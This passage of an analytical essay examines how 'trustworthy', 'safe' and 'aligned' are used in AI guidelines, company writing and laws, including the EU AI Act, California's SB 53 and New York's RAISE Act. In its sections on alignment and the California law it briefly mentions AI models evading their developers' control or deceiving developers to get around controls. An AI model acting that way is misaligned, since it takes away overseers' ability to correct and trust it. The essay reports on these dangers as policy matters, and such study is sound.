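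More than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft. Several complained that it mixed law and ethics, and some suspected ethics washing because it seemed to let companies treat the law as one more value to weigh. The group set up a small legal task force to review the text. In the final version of 8 April 2019, trustworthy AI has to be lawful, ethical and robust, and none of these can substitute for another. The group also made some less protective changes. It dropped the phrase "red lines" and the principle of beneficence, or doing good, leaving respect for autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Smuha recalls beneficence as one of the most disputed points, and says the disagreement was not simply between industry and everyone else.

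The draft's ten requirements became seven, mostly through mergers such as safety with robustness. Concern for society and the environment was new. In the summary on the Commission's website, European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), they ask for roughly the following:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and can supervise the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable and resistant to attack, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
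3. Privacy and data governance: developers respect privacy and control the quality of data and access to it.
4. Transparency: developers can trace and explain decisions, and people know when they are dealing with an AI system.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone, including disabled people.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: AI benefits all human beings, including future generations.
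7. Accountability: outsiders can audit the system, and people it harms can obtain redress.

Several of these outcomes are demanding. The document even says that developers who can find no ethically acceptable trade-off between principles should not proceed with the system "in that form". But the document was voluntary, and its last chapter turned the requirements into questions for developers to ask themselves, such as whether they had carried out a fundamental rights impact assessment. After a trial with volunteers, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published the final list of questions in July 2020 as a self-assessment tool. The European Commission now describes the tool as a checklist, although the group had warned in its draft of the document that trustworthy AI "is not about ticking boxes".

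### Whether a machine can be trustworthy

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who was one of the 52, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" in the week the guidelines came out, because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. In a commentary excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he argued that robust AI would just help an untrustworthy corporation or government behave badly more effectively. He also said the phrase served to develop future markets, with ethical debate as decoration. Yet he considered the guidelines the best in the world on their subject.

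Freiman traces the conceptual objection to philosophers' distinction between trust and reliance, and treats the charge about motive separately. If a shelf I rely on collapses, I am disappointed, but if a friend I trust lets me down, I can feel betrayed, because I expected goodwill or at least a sense of obligation from her. On this view an AI system is like the shelf. Mark Ryan, one of the philosophers Freiman discusses, therefore proposed the term "reliable AI". Freiman also warns that people who describe a system as trustworthy may start to hold it responsible when it fails, and then excuse the humans who could be liable.

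As Smuha points out, the group's final guidelines apply "trustworthy" to both the technology and the people involved, including those who develop, deploy and use the system. This deals with Metzinger's example reasonably well. A dishonest corporation with excellent software would not have trustworthy AI, since the corporation is part of what has to be trustworthy. The awkward consequence is that nobody can establish trustworthiness by testing only the software, as many of the tools sold under the label do.

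Others reject the premise that only humans can be trusted. Freiman cites Braun, Bleher and Hummel, who observe that people speak of trusting a guide dog, a prosthesis or an institution. *Two Dogmas of Trustworthy AI* likewise holds that the objection rests on unwarranted assumptions. The examples show that ordinary usage is broader than the philosophers' definition, but not that the broader usage is harmless. A guide dog is also a strange comparison for a product whose maker profits from being trusted. Deroy (2023), in *The Ethics of Terminology*, examines the legal, psychological and other reasons for keeping the phrase in official documents despite the amount of criticism it attracts.

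Metzinger's view of the ideal was more favourable than "nonsense" suggests. Writing in the German newspaper Tagesspiegel in 2020, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher from the expert group, called the Commission's commitment to trustworthiness praiseworthy, although they also complained that the group's few ethicists had been a "fig leaf". In a 2021 interview with the magazine Forschung & Lehre, Metzinger said Europe's basic idea was exactly right, because if people can't trust American or Chinese technology on ethical grounds, Europe could sell trustworthy technology. He had come to defend a commercial use of the word, provided that the ethics behind it was real.

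### Whether the word works because it is empty

Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, think critics who complain of vagueness have missed its purpose. They borrow the idea of an "empty signifier" from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau. Such a word has some meaning, but people leave it open so that groups with conflicting demands can unite behind it. In their example, supporters of green growth take "sustainability" to mean investing in energy-saving technology, while supporters of degrowth take it to mean using much less energy. Both groups can campaign for sustainability as long as nobody defines it too closely.

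Stamboliev and Christiaens argue that "trustworthy AI" united lawyers, ethicists and companies in the same way. Each found its own demand in one of the three components, and industry's was "robust". Laclau thought that one member of such a coalition usually gets to define the shared term. After a close reading of the guidelines and the expert group's later policy recommendations, Stamboliev and Christiaens conclude that industry defined this one.

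Part of their evidence is the order of events that the guidelines assume: companies innovate, ethical problems arise, and ethicists then deal with them. They also note that the guidelines discuss tensions between ethical principles but hardly any between ethics and profit. Yet when Amazon's experimental recruiting tool turned out to be biased against women, the obstacle to fairness was the company's interest in screening CVs cheaply. Finally, they point out that the self-assessment questions are addressed to the companies that build AI. "Did you assess the type and scope of data in your data sets?" makes sense to a manager at an AI company, but not to an applicant whom the system has rejected.

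The evidence about the questions seems to me the strongest, but I shouldn't

 overstate it. It shows who was to judge compliance, namely the company itself, which is a weakness whatever the word "trustworthy" means. Smuha replies to complaints of this kind that the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, and that expert groups have no power to write binding rules. In June 2019 the same experts, in their policy recommendations, urged the EU to consider making traceability, auditability and checks before release mandatory for AI with a significant effect on people's lives. A coalition that wanted the word as a substitute for law would hardly have asked for that.

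The way the group worked also makes it harder to claim that industry prevailed. The group adopted the text by consensus, and no member published a dissent, though any of them could have. But a consensus rule lets each faction block a clear statement it dislikes, which may help explain why the wording stayed open. The stopping rule is evidence against the suggestion that the group never allowed for abandoning a project, though its words "in that form" leave room to redesign the project and try again. Stamboliev and Christiaens call their own reading partial, and say that industry's dominance does not make the ethics a "useless veneer".

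Seven years later, trust still has no agreed definition. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), based on discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University, attributes this to different worldviews. Some treat trust as something to measure, others as a social relationship, a question of power, or something people check for themselves in daily use. On this account, a word can stay vague without anyone acting strategically. Privacy scholars have had a similar argument. In *The Legal Life of Trust*, Angel (2026) agrees with critics who held that early appeals to trust in that field lent legitimacy to corporate power.

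### "Trustworthy" in international principles, American standards and European law

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in May 2019, a month after the European guidelines. Their heading, "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI", applies "responsible" to people and "trustworthy" to systems. The principles are not binding, but 42 governments signed up to them at once, and the G20 drew on them that June.

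In a law that took effect in January 2021, the US Congress told NIST to write a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI. NIST published it two years later. The framework divides trustworthiness into these characteristics: valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair with harmful bias managed. "Managed" is a weaker commitment than the European "avoided", but a more realistic one, since no one knows how to remove every bias from a large system. None of the characteristics corresponds to the European requirement about society and the environment.

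The EU meanwhile moved to binding rules, while most regulators were issuing guidelines and recommendations, as Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. One purpose of the 2024 AI Act, according to Article 1 as quoted in *Beyond Trustworthy AI*, is to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. The seven requirements appear in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a European law but don't impose duties. According to the European Commission's *Recital 7*, the rules for high-risk systems should take the 2019 guidelines into account. The AI Act's *Recital 27* lists all seven requirements but now calls them "non-binding ethical principles".

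The recital also narrows some of the principles. The 2019 summary included avoiding unfair bias, but the recital mentions only unfair biases "that are prohibited by Union or national law", which leaves out bias that is unfair but legal. The recital explains six of the principles but only names the seventh, accountability, omitting the earlier sentence about redress. Less was lost than the recital alone suggests, because the Act's binding articles impose their own duties on high-risk systems and let people complain to a regulator.

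### "Safe": from machinery to summits

Engineers have long defined "safe" in a way that depends on a value judgement. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for standards committees on how to write about safety, defined safety in 1999 as freedom from unacceptable risk. A machine that injures people can therefore count as safe if it does so rarely enough for the risk to be judged acceptable.

AI researchers took up the word "safe" for a more specific problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can finish faster that way. The paper treats privacy, fairness and deliberate misuse as related but separate subjects.

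Governments widened the meaning of "safe" again in 2023. At the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England that November, 28 countries and the EU agreed that AI should be "safe, in such a way as to be human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". Safety now covered deliberate misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, as well as accidents and loss of control. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below them.

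In 2025 the word "safety" began to disappear from official names. France called its February summit the AI Action Summit, and Tollon and Vallor note that Britain and the United States refused to sign its statement, which asked for AI to be safe, ethical and trustworthy, among other things. On 14 February the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Tollon and Vallor count this as a retreat from responsible AI. The institute's remit did narrow in that respect, but it had never been able to bind companies, and the government said it would keep working on the gravest risks. That July the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which counts as safety research under earlier definitions.

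The American change in wording accompanied a broader change of policy. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In March, *Wired* reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the agreement it offers to outside researchers who work with its institute, and added a request to reduce "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept the job of testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, through voluntary agreements with companies. The order of events fits the common-cause account best, because the new government, which wanted lighter regulation, revoked the order before it changed the vocabulary.

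A change to OpenAI's mission statement attracted similar attention. In its American tax filing for 2023, the company's non-profit parent described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", unconstrained by a need to make money. The filing for 2024 omits "safely" and the clause about money, and gives the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The new wording closely follows the mission statement in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which also lacked "safely", so the deletion is weak evidence of a new attitude. A mission statement in a tax filing also creates very few obligations that an outsider could enforce.

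### "Aligned": whose values, or whose instructions

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the worry behind "aligned" in 1960, before the word was used for AI. He warned that if we give a machine a purpose and can't easily interfere with it afterwards, we should be sure the purpose is the one we really want. In 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed that his field should aim for intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. The Asilomar AI Principles, from a 2017 conference of researchers, include a similar demand for "highly autonomous" systems. At this stage alignment was an openly moral goal, and a very ambitious one because humans disagree about values.

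In 2018 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, defined "aligned" more narrowly, as describing an AI that is trying to do what its operator wants. His definition deliberately does not address whether the operator wants anything good. It also does not require competence, so an aligned system can make terrible mistakes. This made the problem easier to work on and moved the moral question from the machine to the person giving the instructions. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that alignment still involves a moral decision, because a system can behave differently depending on whether it is aligned with someone's instructions, intentions, preferences or interests, and someone has to choose among them.

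For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, then trained the model to give the kinds of answers they preferred. The researchers acknowledged that this aligned the model with the preferences of these contractors, who were following OpenAI's instructions, and not with human values in general. In May 2024, OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Anthropic has published a "constitution" for its Claude models. Developers can now test whether a model follows a written text, which nobody could do with "human values". But if "aligned" means following a specification that the company itself writes, the company can make a model more aligned by changing the specification.

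Some of these specifications include moral content, such as instructions to be honest and to refuse to help with serious harm. The move to specifications therefore kept moral content in the word but changed who decides what it means. Outsiders can at least read a published specification and object to it.

Legislators have rarely used the word "alignment". A recital in the EU AI Act uses it in the technical sense, listing problems of control relating to "alignment with human intent" among the risks of the most capable general-purpose models. The recital imposes no duty. An annex requires developers of those models to describe, in technical documentation kept for regulators, any alignment and fine-tuning they have done, but it does not require the models to be aligned. California's 2025 law on frontier developers instead names dangers, such as a model evading its developer's control or deceiving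 the developer to get around its controls. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require systems to be aligned with human values.

This restraint may be wise. A court can decide whether a model escaped its developer's control and someone died, but would struggle to decide whether the model had been trying to do what its operator wanted. A legal duty to be "aligned" would also require an answer to Gabriel's question, and if the statute didn't give one, the developer's specification would be the obvious substitute.

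## What word counts show

The documents that made the four words famous may not be typical of what companies and governments write, so researchers have counted words across larger collections. These counts can show whether one vocabulary is replacing another.

### OpenAI's articles and papers

For *Competing visions of ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles that OpenAI posted in the News and Research sections of its website between December 2015 and July 2025. They also reviewed 180 publications that OpenAI wrote or co-wrote. Their software reduced words to a basic form and grouped related ones, so that "safe", "safety" and "safely" counted as one concept.

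Only 16 of the web articles (3.8%) used any form of "ethic", compared with 31 of the publications (17.2%). Eleven of the 16 articles used it once, and none used it more than three times. The article that used it most announced a new chief compliance officer, and the word came up because he had been "Chief Ethics and Compliance Officer" at Uber. One of the hits in the publications is a citation of a dataset called ETHICS.

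Wilfley and colleagues suggest that academic readers and outside co-authors encourage OpenAI to discuss ethics. Two of the three publications that use the word most had outside co-authors. But length may explain some of the gap, since a long research paper is more likely than a short news post to include any given word.

The preprint, *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), lists mentions in the web articles year by year. These are the figures for eight of its nine main keywords in five of the years:

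| Word | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| policy | 27 | 20 | 92 | 122 | 57 |
| trustworthy | 5 | 3 | 32 | 51 | 24 |
| responsible | 8 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| governance | 1 | 0 | 33 | 18 | 5 |
| alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

The yearly figures in the "ethics" row look slightly too low. They add up to 16 mentions for the decade, but eleven articles use the word once and five use it two or three times, which makes 21 to 26 mentions. The row may be counting articles instead, since there are also 16 of those. The correction would hardly matter, because even 26 mentions in a decade is far fewer than the 687 mentions of safety in a single year.

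"Policy" is a better example of how word counts can mislead. It appeared 143 times in 2017, more than in any other year. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, a "policy" is the rule the system uses to choose its next action. Wilfley and colleagues saw from phrases such as "policy gradient" that this was the usual meaning in 2017. Anyone who looked only at the totals would have concluded that OpenAI's interest in governance peaked that year.

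### What "safety" came to signal

Wilfley and colleagues extracted recurring two- and three-word phrases to see how OpenAI used "safety". The phrases included "concrete safety problem" between 2016 and 2018, "safety bounty" and "safety incident" between 2020 and 2022, references to the company's Safety and Security Committee in 2023 and 2024, and "safety check" and "safety testing" in 2025. The researchers conclude that the word had come to signal compliance, governance and evaluation more than ethics.

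The phrases show that OpenAI increasingly attached the word "safety" to tests and committees, but they are examples, and Wilfley and colleagues do not report what share of each year's mentions was procedural. "Safety testing" also keeps some moral content, because somebody has to decide which test results are too dangerous to accept. Whether a bad result stops a release depends on OpenAI's safety policy, and counting how often its website mentions safety doesn't help answer that.

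Wilfley and colleagues also found that OpenAI had changed the tag on its 2023 article "Planning for AGI and beyond". The tag was "Safety & Alignment" in an archived copy on the Wayback Machine, and is now only "Safety". They take this as evidence that OpenAI uses tags to signal how it wants people to see its work. I don't think one article can support that. The tag lost "alignment", not "ethics", and a web team merging categories would have made the same change.

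In July 2025, 52 OpenAI research articles still had the tag "Ethics & Safety", but only 7 of them used any form of "ethic" in the text. This fits the suspicion that the word had become just a label. But the other 45 were not necessarily mislabelled, because an article about biased outputs deals with an ethical problem whether or not it uses the word.

### Whether moral words declined

In Wilfley and colleagues' figures on OpenAI, the web articles have no recorded mentions of "ethics" from 2015 to 2018, and the word peaked in 2024. It was always rare, and other words grew much faster, but these figures don't support their claim that OpenAI "increasingly omits an ethics vocabulary".

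Part of that growth probably came from OpenAI publishing more. For example, the number of its news articles tagged "Safety" rose from 2 in 2022 to 13 in 2023. Without the total number of articles or words for each year, nobody can convert the mentions into rates.

*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of company annual reports, found that the number of reports mentioning AI risk rose about 23-fold, from 28 in 2020 to 643 in 2025. But the collection also grew, and the share of reports mentioning AI risk rose only about 15-fold, from 2.8% to 41.2%, so the raw count overstated the increase by about half. The study also suggests that companies mostly added generic remarks about AI while keeping their specific disclosures. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, where use of "safety" multiplied and use of "ethics" did not fall.

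We can work around the missing totals by comparing words with each other within a year, but the result depends on how we classify *safe*. Wilfley and colleagues describe "safety", "trust" and "responsibility" as procedural vocabulary, although all three are moral words in ordinary speech. If we count *safe*, *trustworthy*, *responsible* and *ethics* as moral, and *risk*, *policy* and *governance* as procedural, the moral words make up 53% of the mentions in 2022 and 60% in 2024. If we count *safe* as procedural instead, the moral share is only 6% in 2022 and 7% in 2024.

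So OpenAI's language looks either mostly moral or overwhelmingly procedural, depending on how one word is classified. The moral share rises slightly under both classifications. If the comparison starts in 2019, it falls under both (from 74% to 60%, or from 8% to 7%), but the name of Safety Gym, an OpenAI testing platform released that year, adds to the count for "safety". I wouldn't put much weight on any of these trends.

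The absence of a word is also weak evidence that a subject is absent. *Mapping AI Ethics* (Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, 2024) covers 436 charters and manifestos from companies, governments, universities and other bodies. All were selected because they discuss AI ethics, yet only 81.6% contain a form of "ethic". Because of that selection, it would be unfair to compare this figure with OpenAI's 3.8%. Some of the missing words may be in files that the software failed to read, since it found the word "use" in only 331 documents. The software also discarded words of fewer than three letters, so "AI" does not appear in the list of the most common words.

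### The AI Act and American executive orders

Wording can also differ between governments. Nizza (2025), in *Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility*, compared the EU AI Act with four executive orders on AI that President Trump issued in 2025, leaving out President Biden's earlier order. His main measure, TF-IDF, gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in a text, and less weight if other texts also contain it. With only two bodies of text, the reduction for shared words has little effect. Under the default settings of the software he used, a word that occurs in one of them counts about 1.4 times as much as a word that occurs in both.

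The Act's most distinctive words included "high-risk", "provider", "conformity" and "compliance". The orders more often used "national", "promote" and "support". Nizza interprets the European system as one that imposes legal obligations in advance, and the American system as one that relies on executive direction to encourage innovation.

The Act's wording is more procedural than that of the orders, yet it imposes binding duties on AI companies, while Nizza finds almost no vocabulary of binding obligations on private companies in the orders. This counts against a simple version of the narrowing account, in which procedural wording always goes with lighter duties. It doesn't test whether wording changes duties over time, because the two texts come from different governments and serve different purposes.

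Word counts can't measure obligation, as the use of "shall" shows. The word has a weight of 0.71 in the American orders and 0.36 in the Act, which would wrongly suggest that the orders are stricter for AI companies. In the orders, the president mostly uses "shall" to instruct federal agencies. Nizza explains the lower European figure by saying that the Act often states obligations without such verbs. A simpler explanation is that the Act has more than 170 recitals, which by EU drafting convention avoid "shall" because they impose no duties. They lower the word's frequency in the whole text without weakening the articles.

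Counts of moral words can mislead in the same way. "Unbiased" appears only in the orders, one of which uses it to demand that AI bought by the government have no ideological slant. The Act doesn't use the word but contains protections against discrimination.

Nizza's sentiment scores need even more care because they measure the tone of chatbots' comments about the laws, not the tone of the laws themselves. He asked four chatbots to assess the two sets of texts, then used software to rate how positive their comments were. Comments from Mistral, whose developer is French, were more positive about the AI Act, and those from the three American chatbots were more positive about the orders. Nizza acknowledges that the developers' locations may have influenced this, and that the sample is too small to tell. He also claims that his analysis confirms the need for a hybrid of the two systems, but a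 difference in vocabulary can't show which law works better, or whether a hybrid would work better than either.

### Reading sentences instead of counting words

Some of these problems disappear if researchers code whole sentences. Lee (2026), in *Metadata-Conditioned Moral Grammars*, proposes to do this for policy documents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Lee would record who must act in each sentence, how strong the verb is, and whether there are hedges or conditions. Language models would help with the coding, and people would interpret the patterns. The method could distinguish "we will test every model" from "models may be tested where appropriate", which look alike in a count of the word "test". Lee has so far published a plan with no figures, so the paper's claim that the study "demonstrates" differences in how documents organise responsibility is premature.

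Hasib and Eko (2026), in *Between Duty and Discipline*, read and coded two complete documents by hand, the EU AI Act (123 pages without annexes) and the United Nations report *Governing AI for Humanity* (72 pages). They give no word counts. They drew their categories from Kant's ethics, which requires people to treat others as ends and never merely as means, and from "techno-governmentality", their term for governing people through technology, for example by monitoring and classifying them.

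Hasib and Eko found both in each document. The Act attaches moral reasons to quite different duties. It bans manipulative AI outright on the ground that it violates human dignity. It also requires people who deploy deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, which Hasib and Eko trace to a Kantian duty to tell the truth. The Act acknowledges that live facial recognition can make people feel constantly watched, yet permits it under some conditions.

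They count transparency and accountability as features of both logics, so their finding that both are present is less surprising. They report no measure of how often two coders agreed. One of their summary tables gives identical text for the Act's privacy protections and its risk-based regulation. More importantly, they conclude that technical compliance often replaces real protection for people's rights under the Act. They cite other scholars for parts of that argument, but coding the text of a law can't establish how companies or regulators apply it.

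### Ethics washing goes beyond the counts

Wilfley and colleagues go further than Hasib and Eko, saying that their results "identified significant ethics washing" at OpenAI. Bietti uses the term to mean a self-interested show of ethics, so the accusation requires evidence about OpenAI's image, conduct and motives. The word counts are evidence only about its image. For the word "ethics", they are even evidence against the accusation, since a company that uses the word in fewer than 4% of its articles is making little effort to improve its image with it.

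The researchers could reply that "safety" and "responsible" are now the words used for show. That is plausible, but showing it would require evidence that OpenAI's conduct fell short of what it said about safety. They also interviewed no staff or people affected by AI, so their study can't support their claims that OpenAI's wording changed its design process or alienated affected communities. They themselves call for research that compares companies' statements with their technical practices, and for studies of other firms.

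George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* describes a study which found that terms for responsible AI made up 0.004% of the words in technical documentation from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, or one word in 25,000. Technical documentation is largely about how systems work, so a low figure there is weak evidence about a company's priorities. The study also found that chatbots gave vague answers about fairness and democratic values, and the researchers suggested that these principles were not part of the chatbots' training. But training a chatbot to avoid controversy could just as easily produce vague answers.

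Researchers studying "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate their use of AI, have faced the same gap between talk and action. According to *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), early studies counted AI keywords in annual reports and earnings calls. Later work compared companies' talk with signs of action, such as the proportion of AI-related jobs in their employees' résumés. A similar study of ethics washing could compare a company's statements about safety with the tests it ran and the releases it delayed.

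*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the content of companies' published commitments on several dimensions, including governance, where Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35% and Microsoft 25%. These scores come closer to measuring duties than a count of the word "safety" does, although the study warns that a company's internal practice may be stronger or weaker than its published framework.

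## Successive drafts of guidelines and laws compared

Comparing two versions of the same text avoids most of these problems, because a reader can check what a sentence required before it was changed. Legislatures also often record who wanted the change. Drafters removed the strictest wording from drafts of the European guidelines of 2019 and of AI laws in California, New York and Colorado, but the effect on the duties varied.

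### "Red lines" in the European guidelines

The European expert group at first planned to name uses of AI that Europe should never allow. It asked the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define these "red lines". Klöver and Fanta, who interviewed members for *No red lines*, report that the pair held several workshops and proposed limits in areas such as autonomous weapons research, citizen scoring, automated facial recognition and AI systems that operate in disguise. The final guidelines do not contain the terms "red lines" or "non-negotiable". They refer instead to "concerns" and "tensions", and call for developers to weigh principles against each other and document the result.

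Metzinger said that industry members had pushed for the deletion. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who led the trade association Digitaleurope, as one of them. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment, so this account comes from two members who lost the argument. Klöver and Fanta count 26 of the 52 members as representatives of companies or their associations, and only four as experts in ethics. The group worked by consensus, so the industry members were more than enough to block a phrase. But Bergmann worked for a company, so the division wasn't simply between industry and ethicists. Two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave unless the group cut a section on long-term risks such as AI systems becoming independent of people. The group reduced it to a footnote.

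The guidelines still treat some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, so Metzinger's complaint that they no longer had any non-negotiable principles goes a little too far. They mainly lost specificity. In this case the more moral wording was also easier to evade, because a government can more easily dispute whether it is respecting its citizens' dignity than whether it is scoring them.

The guidelines were voluntary in any case, so a red line in them would have bound nobody. In June 2019 the same group recommended that the EU ban the mass scoring of individuals, and the AI Act of 2024 now has binding rules on three of the four subjects:

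| Proposed red line | What the AI Act does |
|---|---|
| Research on autonomous weapons | Nothing, because the Act excludes military uses |
| Scoring citizens | Bans it for companies and governments if the score leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages |
| Identifying people automatically by their faces | Bans live use by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people |
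| AI that operates in disguise | Requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI |

Legislators also widened the Act's bans before passing it. The European Commission's 2021 proposal banned social scoring only by public authorities or on their behalf, but the final Act extends the ban to companies. Legislators added bans on collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet and, with exceptions, on using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in school. A company that breaks one of the Act's bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

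The Act's term for these uses, "prohibited AI practices", is drier than "red lines" but a much stronger commitment. Anyone tracking only the phrase "red lines" would have recorded its loss in 2019 and missed the later bans. Metzinger, who had accused companies of ethics washing, could fairly argue that they still gained almost six years, because the bans did not apply until February 2025. Klöver and Fanta report that the expert group interrupted its work on legal recommendations in November 2018 to finish the guidelines on time. That explains several months of the delay, but most of the rest was spent drafting and negotiating the Act.

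### From SB 1047 to SB 53 in California

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), developers would also have had to hire independent auditors and put safeguards in place before training a model, including the ability to shut it down completely. A new state board would have issued guidance and set auditing standards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Wiener introduced SB 53 the next year, and it became law in September 2025.

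SB 53 requires a large developer to write and publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it approaches ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessments and cybersecurity. It must also publish a report with each new model, send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using its models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law does not ban releasing a dangerous model.

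SB 53 also does not set a standard for the framework. According to the committee, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, so a developer could set a very high threshold for danger and still comply. But the law does require developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company chooses to include an outcome duty in its framework, such as a promise not to release a model above a certain level of risk, the state can fine the company for breaking it.

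The bill became weaker on its way through the legislature. The committee lists 13 ways in which legislators had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". These are the ones that most affect the answers to the five questions:

- They dropped independent audits, which were to begin in 2030.
- They replaced "safety and security protocols" with "frontier AI frameworks", simplified the disclosures and applied the framework only to large developers.
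- They raised the annual revenue that makes a developer "large" from $100 million to $500 million.
- They limited certain kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.
- They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.
- They replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries for the state.
- They removed contractors, who might include outside testers, from the protections for whistleblowers.

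The new name probably mattered least, since "protocol" and "framework" are both procedural words. The change to which incidents must be reported matters much more. If thieves steal a frontier model's weights, the numbers that would let them run it themselves, the developer has to report the theft only if it results in death or bodily injury, by which time a warning may be too late. A federal proposal, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act*, uses almost the same definition but omits that condition.

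SB 1047 never took effect, so before SB 53 Californians relied mostly on companies' voluntary promises. SB 53 was an improvement on these. The committee quotes a letter from the AI developer Anthropic, which supported the bill and said it would formalise what several leading companies already did. Anthropic also argued that without such a law, competition could lead companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

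### New York's RAISE Act before and after March 2026

New York's legislature passed its own bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The version she signed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), contained two outcome duties. A large developer had to implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create such a risk. "Deploy" covered releases to customers and most uses by the developer.

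Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the earlier article and replaces it with one that closely follows California's and omits both outcome duties. The opening legislative findings still state that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care", but the transparency and reporting duties do not require it. The law is still called the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, so it keeps its most prominent moral word, "Responsible", without its strictest duty.

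The five questions show how closely the two states' laws converged:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (December 2025) | RAISE Act (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it forbid or require? | No release at unreasonable risk; safeguards; shutdown ability; audits | Publish and follow a framework; publish model reports; report incidents | No deployment at unreasonable risk; safeguards; publish a protocol; report incidents | As SB 53, plus registration with the state |
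| Whom does it bind? | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; the framework only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | As SB 53 |
| Where is the threshold for acceptable risk? | "Unreasonable risk" | Wherever the developer's framework puts it | "Unreasonable risk" | Wherever the developer's framework puts it |
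| Who judges? | Auditors, the attorney general and courts | The developer judges the risk; the state checks whether it published, reported and followed its framework | The attorney general and courts | As SB 53, with a new state office |
| What follows a breach? | Up to 10% of the cost of computing for training, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

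For a model that cost $100 million in computing, SB 1047's percentage-based fines would have been $10 million and $30 million, the same as New York's original fines. For a model that cost $1 billion, they would have been $100 million and $300 million. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

The amendments in New York also added protections that the version of December 2025 lacked:

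- Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, has to publish a report with each new model.
- Large developers have to send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.
- If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Other critical incidents still have to reach the state within 72 hours.
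- Large developers have to register, disclose certain owners and help pay for the new oversight office.
- The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* points out that the regulator can write rules to implement the Act, a power that SB 53 does not broadly grant.

The amendments widened the definition of serious harm in some ways. They lowered the threshold for deaths and serious injuries from 100 people to more than 50. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that they also removed a requirement that harm inflicted by another person, such as a terrorist using the model, be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That requirement would have excluded many cases of misuse.

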